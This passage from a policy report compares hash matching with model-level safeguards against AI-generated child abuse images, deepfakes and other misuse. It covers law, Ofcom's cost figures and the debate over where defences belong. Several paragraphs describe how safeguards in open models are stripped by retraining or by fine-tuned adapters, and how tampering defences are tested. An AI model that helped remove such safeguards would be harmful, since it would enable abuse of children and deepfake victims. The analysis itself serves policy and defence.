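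A hosting site can delete only its own copy of an adapter, but a law against possession also applies to copies on people's computers. In February 2025 the UK government announced an offence of making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply a generator of child sexual abuse images. According to IWF, the Crime and Policing Bill, which contained the offence, was close to final approval in March 2026. Pandey reports that adapting or distributing such a model has since become illegal.

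The UK government also promised in December 2025 to outlaw nudification tools, and said in January 2026 that it would do so through the same bill. These tools are harder to define. An adapter trained on abuse images and an app that advertises undressing people both have an obvious purpose, but a general image editor that will undress people on request also has many legitimate uses.

Permission to test models could help before they are released. Under the UK's plan, approved bodies would no longer need to test with stand-ins such as a child wearing glasses. The IWF welcomed the plan in March 2026 and hopes to be one of the testers. A useful test of an open model would have to include fine-tuned copies.

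The EU is also working on a criminal law, a revised Child Sexual Abuse Directive that would make it a crime to create, fine-tune, possess, distribute or offer a model designed to produce CSAM. Lawmakers were still negotiating it on 24 March 2026, when the IWF called for a ban without exceptions in *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026). The AI Act's new ban on systems that generate such images is aimed mainly at companies, whereas the directive would also apply to an individual who fine-tunes a model at home.

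IWF reports that no US federal law explicitly criminalised CSAM generators as of March 2026. In Arkansas, the attorney general has been able since April 2025 to sue the developer or provider of an image generator used to make an unlawful deepfake, if the technology lacked "reasonable safeguards". As under the EU's AI Act, someone will have to decide what is reasonable for an open model, and whether a filter that any user can switch off is enough.

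## Cost and durability compared

Whether a safeguard is reasonable depends partly on its cost and how long it keeps working. Ofcom's *Protecting people from illegal harms online* (2024) estimates, in 2023 prices, what one service would pay to start hash matching, which checks uploads against lists of known CSAM.

| Cost | Low | High | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the system (once) | £17,000 | £339,000 | About two months' work at median UK pay, or 18 months' at double that |
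| Maintenance (yearly) | £4,000 | £85,000 | A quarter of the building cost |
| Software, hardware and hash lists (yearly) | £1,000 | £1 million | Rises with the number of users; the top figure is a theoretical service that reaches everyone in the UK |
| Review and reporting (yearly) | £18,000 | £55,000 | A high-risk service with 700,000 monthly UK users |

The building work includes an engineer's time and an equal amount of time from other staff, such as product managers and lawyers. Google told Ofcom that such broad assumptions couldn't produce reliable costs, and others thought the estimates were too low. The European Commission had assumed much less work, 120 hours to build a system.

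### Two services worked through

Ofcom also put a value on the benefits. For a real service that already matches hashes, it calculated how many reports per user gave police enough information to act on. It counted only 40% of these, because its codes can't recommend scanning private messages. It then assumed that police protect about one child from contact abuse for every ten such reports. It valued protecting each child at £107,731, the Home Office's estimate of the cost of contact abuse, adjusted for inflation.

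The table shows the smallest and largest of Ofcom's three hypothetical services. The numbers of children are calculated from the yearly values.

| | File-sharing service, 70,000 monthly UK users | Medium-risk service, 7 million monthly UK users |
|---|---|---|
| Building cost | £17,000 to £339,000 | £17,000 to £339,000 |
| Yearly running cost | £8,000 to £91,000 | £118,000 to £224,000 |
| Children protected per year | 0.7 | 6.4 |
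| Yearly benefit | £72,000 | £692,000 |
| Ten-year cost | £73,000 to £997,000 | £883,000 to £1,971,000 |
| Ten-year benefit | £527,000 | £6,224,000 |
| Benefit divided by cost | 7.2 to 0.5 | 7.1 to 3.2 |

In the cheapest case, the small service pays £4,000 a year for maintenance and £1,000 for technology, which leaves about £3,000 for review. In the most expensive case, the large service pays £85,000 for maintenance and roughly £100,000 for technology, which leaves about £35,000 for review. Ofcom considers it very unlikely that a service this small would have high costs or that one this large would have low costs, so the relevant ratios are 7.2 and 3.2.

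The ten-year totals give less weight to later years, at a discount rate of 3.5%. If B is the building cost, paid in the first year, and R is the running cost in each of the other nine, the total is

B / 1.035 + R × (1/1.035² + … + 1/1.035¹⁰) ≈ 0.97B + 7.35R

For the large service with high costs, this gives about £1.98 million, close to Ofcom's figure. The small service's benefits also fit the formula. But the large service's benefits should be 7.35 × £692,000, or about £5.1 million. Ofcom's £6.2 million is the undiscounted sum of nine years of benefits, and its figure for the middle service has the same discrepancy. Discounting lowers the large service's benefit-cost ratio from 3.2 to 2.6, so the benefits still clearly exceed the costs.

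To cover its costs, the small service would have to lead police to one child about every 11 years, and the large one to about five children every two years.

The weakest number in the calculation is the rate of one child per ten reports. It rests on an assumption that 40% of the children whom British police protect from sexual abuse depend on hash-matching reports, which comes from one industry expert's estimate of 30% to 50%. Ofcom withheld the police figures behind the rate, so outsiders can't recalculate it. Ofcom also accepts that a protected child may already have suffered some harm, in which case the full £107,731 is too high. However, its total omits the distress of victims whose pictures circulate and any harm to people who come across them by accident.

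The calculation counts only children whom police protect after a report, so it doesn't rely on the disputed claim that viewing abuse images leads to contact abuse. But it assumes that offenders share known images. If half of those who now do so switched to newly generated ones, the benefits would fall by about half while most of the costs would remain. The large service's ratio of benefits to costs would then be about 1.3.

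Ofcom's estimates cover only CSAM. According to Murray, the code changes now before Parliament also recommend hash matching for terrorist material. A service that already has a matching system could presumably add another list for much less than a new system would cost, though its moderators would need more time to distinguish propaganda from news.

### Costs that fall on other people

Some of the cost falls on the charities that keep the lists. Ofcom reports that the IWF expected small and medium services to bring in little revenue, though each would need due diligence, contracts, monitoring and compliance work, and that it couldn't predict how many would apply. Its fees start at £1,000 a year, which covers the hash list and matching software such as PhotoDNA. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection gives its lists to several small companies free. Small services can afford hash matching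 at these prices partly because somebody else pays for the analysts.

Ofcom does count reviewers' wages. It based its estimate on a company that employs about one moderator for every 500 UK reports a year, which costs £77 per report at median pay. That is only about two UK reports per moderator per working day, so moderators presumably spend much of their time on false matches and material unconnected with the UK.

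False flags can raise this cost considerably. At Ofcom's lower wage of £20 an hour, and at ten seconds per picture, reviewing the 10,000 daily flags of a detector with 90% precision would cost about £560 a day. Reviewing the 109,000 daily flags of a detector with 8% precision would cost about £6,000 a day, or £2.2 million a year, to find the same 9,000 harmful images each day. Companies told Ofcom that they also spend money on moderators' wellbeing. Ofcom acknowledged this spending but didn't add it to the total, and it put no value on the harm moderators suffer from viewing the images.

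The totals also exclude harm to users whom a service wrongly reports. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, warned Ofcom that a mistaken report to the National Crime Agency carries "a particular risk of serious damage" to the person. If each mistake cost someone £10,000 in legal fees, lost files and lost work, about six mistakes a year would cancel out the small service's net benefit. Ofcom's comparison therefore holds only if people check matches carefully before reporting anyone.

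### What model safeguards cost

Research papers report some costs of model safeguards, mainly computing time and lost performance. Running the filter that O'Brien and colleagues used to remove text about biological threats would cost about $9,000 at $3 per processor-hour. That is a small fraction of the cost of training, and the fraction should be even smaller for larger models, because the cost of filtering depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model. Designing the filter and checking what it removes add to the expense.

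The cost of refusal training is harder to estimate because developers use the same training to make a model helpful and polite. Its main drawback for users is that the model sometimes wrongly declines requests. Some defences against tampering reduce a model's usefulness far more. TAR, for example, more than halved one model's general-knowledge score. A developer may also lose users to a less restricted model, as Stability AI seems to have done with Stable Diffusion 2.x.

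Testing is a recurring cost because each new model needs new tests, and an open model also needs tests on altered copies. Hossain and colleagues made 360 attempts to tamper with each model they tested. A large company can afford such testing more easily than a university group. Kamachee and colleagues say staged release may also be more onerous for small developers and academics. Detection tools need testing too, but according to MLex, Ofcom rejected mandatory independent tests of them for now, partly because of cost.

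Withholding a model's weights is the most certain way to keep control of its safeguards, but it gives up the benefits of open release. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to countries' GDP in the long run. They accept that there is little direct evidence for open AI models, which may add more or less than that. Open weights also let outside researchers study a model's safety without the developer's permission.

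Outsiders can therefore check only some of the costs on each side. The wages and hours behind Ofcom's estimates are public, as are the IWF's fees, but Ofcom withheld the staffing and police figures of the companies and agencies it consulted. Developers of open video models disclose much less. In the English-language reports of ten model families, Kamachee and colleagues found no mention of staged release or of training to suppress sexual content. They explain that describing precautions exposes a developer to criticism that competitors avoid by saying nothing.

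Even complete accounts from developers wouldn't be enough to calculate a ratio like Ofcom's. That would also require knowing how many people give up when a model refuses, and what they would otherwise have done.

Each platform has to pay for its own hash-matching system, so 1,000 services like the small one Ofcom describes would spend at least £73 million in total over ten years. A developer pays once to filter a model's training data, and the filter affects everyone who uses the unaltered model. But it has no effect on other developers' models, whereas hash matching works on pictures from any source.

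### How long each control lasts

A hash entry does not expire, and it can still be useful decades later because offenders keep sharing old images. Each entry covers only one picture, while a model can refuse requests that nobody has made before. If the model is open, however, its refusals last only until someone removes them.

| Control | What it needs to keep working | Who must cooperate | How to repair it |
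|---|---|---|---|
| Hash matching | New entries, and services that can still see uploads | The keepers of the list and every service where copies appear | Add missed copies and delete wrong entries; a new algorithm means rehashing the originals |
| Classifier at upload | Retraining as generated images change | Each service, and an organisation that may lawfully train on abuse images | Retrain it or change the threshold |
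| Refusals and filters in a hosted model | Monitoring, and new tests after each change | The operator | Update the service for all users at once |
| Refusals in an open model | Users who leave them in place | Everyone who downloads the model | Publish a safer version, which users may ignore |
| Filtered training data in an open model | Attackers who lack the missing data | The developer before release, and its competitors | Train a new model; the old one stays available |

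A hash entry may last indefinitely, but the service has to keep checking content against it. When Meta encrypted Messenger, for example, its servers could no longer check private messages against hash lists. Offenders can also move to a service that doesn't check. Digital Watch's *Ofcom updates enforcement programme on CSAM risks in file-sharing services* describes two services under investigation that redirected users to another file-sharing site, Pixeldrain. Ofcom found that Pixeldrain hadn't taken appropriate measures against CSAM either. After Ofcom intervened, the provider installed perceptual hash matching.

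That case shows that a regulator can close a gap in distribution controls one service at a time, though offenders may then move again. Ofcom had already removed the minimum number of users for file-sharing services with a high risk of CSAM, partly to discourage such moves. No regulator can close a gap this way in an open model that people have already downloaded.

Licences don't solve this problem, because a developer can forbid certain uses but may not find out when someone breaks the terms. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta's open models, which people allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI acknowledges that developers can't easily monitor such models after release. It encourages them to concentrate on safeguards before release, document the model clearly and warn those who build on it about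 the risks.

The operator of a hosted model can remove a filter as quickly as it can improve one. Hash lists depend less on any one company's decision, because if one service stops matching against them, others continue. To last, both controls need continued funding and someone who notices if it stops.

### Which control works against which harm

The table compares the controls for five kinds of misuse. It assumes a hosted model with competent safeguards, which Grok's image tool did not have.

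| Harm | Distribution controls | Model-level safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Re-shared CSAM | Strong on services that scan, because most simple copies match a listed hash | None, because the image already exists |
| New generated CSAM | Limited: a classifier may catch the first upload, but nothing catches a picture that its maker keeps | Strong in a hosted model; weak in an open one, which users can retrain |
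| Sexual deepfakes of a known person | Useful once the victim or a moderator has hashed the fake | Strong if a hosted model declines to undress real people; weak in open models |
| Terrorist propaganda | Good for videos and manifestos that supporters share unaltered; poor for reworded text | Hosted models can decline to write new propaganda, but can't affect existing footage |
| Private text assistance | Almost none, because the user needn't post anything | Refusals and monitoring in hosted models; filtered training data may keep precise facts out of open ones |

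Only distribution controls have much effect on re-shared CSAM, and only model safeguards have much effect on private text assistance. A government that paid for hash matching alone would do almost nothing about chatbots that help people plan crimes. One that regulated only models would leave photographs of real abuse in circulation, including those taken before image generators existed.

There is more choice between controls for the other three harms, but the controls act at different times. If a hosted model refuses to make a fake nude of a pupil, her classmates never see one, whereas some of them may already have saved the fake by the time she reports it and a platform blocks it. Distribution controls are still necessary for fakes made with open models, or with apps whose operators are unwilling to refuse such requests.

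Model refusals probably do less to limit terrorist propaganda than blocking known videos and manifestos does. People wrote propaganda without AI, and a platform can remove an AI-written post under the same rules as any other.

### Where defences belong

People who work on these controls disagree about which should come first. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the two approaches useful names. Upstream safety concerns a general model's behaviour, such as whether it will explain how to make a bomb. Downstream safety assesses a system in the setting where people will use it, as engineers do when they test a self-driving car for particular roads and speed limits.

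In their March 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for the downstream approach. They compare trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad things. They think the AI field wrongly assumes that safety is a property of models. They say this assumption has led companies to invest heavily in red teaming, and policymakers to look for an amount of training computation above which a model becomes dangerous.

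The best argument for this view is that harm often depends on facts the model doesn't have. Suppose someone asks for an email telling staff to reset their passwords. An IT department and a thief could use the same text and differ only in where the link leads. An email provider can check the link and see whether the sender has written to thousands of strangers. A model that refused all such requests would annoy every IT department, while a thief could still copy a genuine email. Downstream defences such as these also work whatever tool the thief used.

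However, the operator of a hosted model sees both the request and the result, so it sometimes knows more than anyone downstream. Some requests can be judged with hardly any context, since almost nobody has a lawful reason to generate CSAM. And if the user never shares the result, no downstream service can check it. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that some measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. His view fits the five harms better than a general rule for or against model safeguards.

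Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and others have also proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to what people could already do with existing tools. If a model gives a fraudster nothing better than a template from the web, making it refuse prevents very little fraud. The marginal risk is higher for sexual deepfakes. Kamachee and colleagues recount that before 2022, a convincing fake usually took skill and time with photo-editing software. Open image generators removed much of that work.

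Marginal risk depends on the baseline. If each of five new models makes misuse 10% easier than the one before, every developer can truthfully say that its own model added little, even though together the five made misuse about 61% easier. A regulator could avoid this by comparing each model with what was possible at a fixed date, such as the year before open image generators appeared. But that would hold the fifth developer responsible for abilities that people would have even if it released nothing. Marginal risk is therefore more useful for estimating what one release would change than for judging the effect of the whole industry.

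The opposite view is that developers must make tools safe by design, because downstream controls arrive after the harm. The charity IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) calls on the UK government to make companies evaluate and safeguard models before release. Helen Rance of the National Crime Agency supports the call for industry to stop the harm at its source. She says British police already arrest nearly 1,000 people and protect more than 1,200 children a month in connection with online sexual abuse, and can't deal with AI-generated material alone.

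This argument is strongest for abuse images, because making one already wrongs the child it shows. The IWF also cites a poll of 2,204 UK adults, in which 82% wanted the government to ensure AI systems are safe by design. The poll shows public support for the aim, but it is little evidence of whether available safeguards can achieve it or what people would give up for them.

Kamachee and colleagues also argue that because a small number of developers and hosting sites supply the models behind a huge number of images, precautions at those companies and sites can affect many people at once. They concede that a model needs the same, or nearly the same, abilities to make consensual sexual images as to make abusive ones. A safeguard that prevents the abusive images will therefore usually damage the model's ability to make consensual ones, which some countries may protect as free expression.

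A more serious objection is that careful developers achieve little while unsafeguarded models remain available. Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. The share of misuse that a safeguard prevents is roughly

u × g

where u is the share of would-be misusers who would have used that model, and g is the share of those who give up when it doesn't cooperate, instead of finding another. If u is 60% and g is 20%, the safeguard prevents 12% of misuse. If every alternative is just as good and just as easy to find, g is close to zero.

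Kamachee and colleagues reply that extra effort does deter people. They add that early decisions shape what later developers and users consider normal, and that a safeguard lets the law target people who deliberately remove it. In the formula, g should rise as more developers take precautions, because fewer easy alternatives remain. An old unsafeguarded model may also lose users as better ones appear. These are good reasons to expect some benefit, but they don't establish how large it is.

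The two camps agree on more than their slogans suggest. Kamachee and colleagues don't want to prohibit powerful open models, which they think help safety research and spread power more widely. Özcan and colleagues would let developers publish weights once they show that the risks are manageable. The IWF itself runs one of the main hash lists. The UK Parliament has banned nudification tools and set a 48-hour limit for removing intimate images. Ofcom expects these laws, together with hash matching, to make a material difference.

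The remaining disagreement is largely about g and whose decision determines it. Most people who make fake nudes probably don't install a model themselves. Kamachee and colleagues cite a count of 34 providers of synthetic intimate images whose websites received more than 24 million visitors in September 2023. These visitors might well give up if the sites closed. But a safeguard in an open model has to stop the site's operator, who has more skill than the visitors and earns money by removing it.
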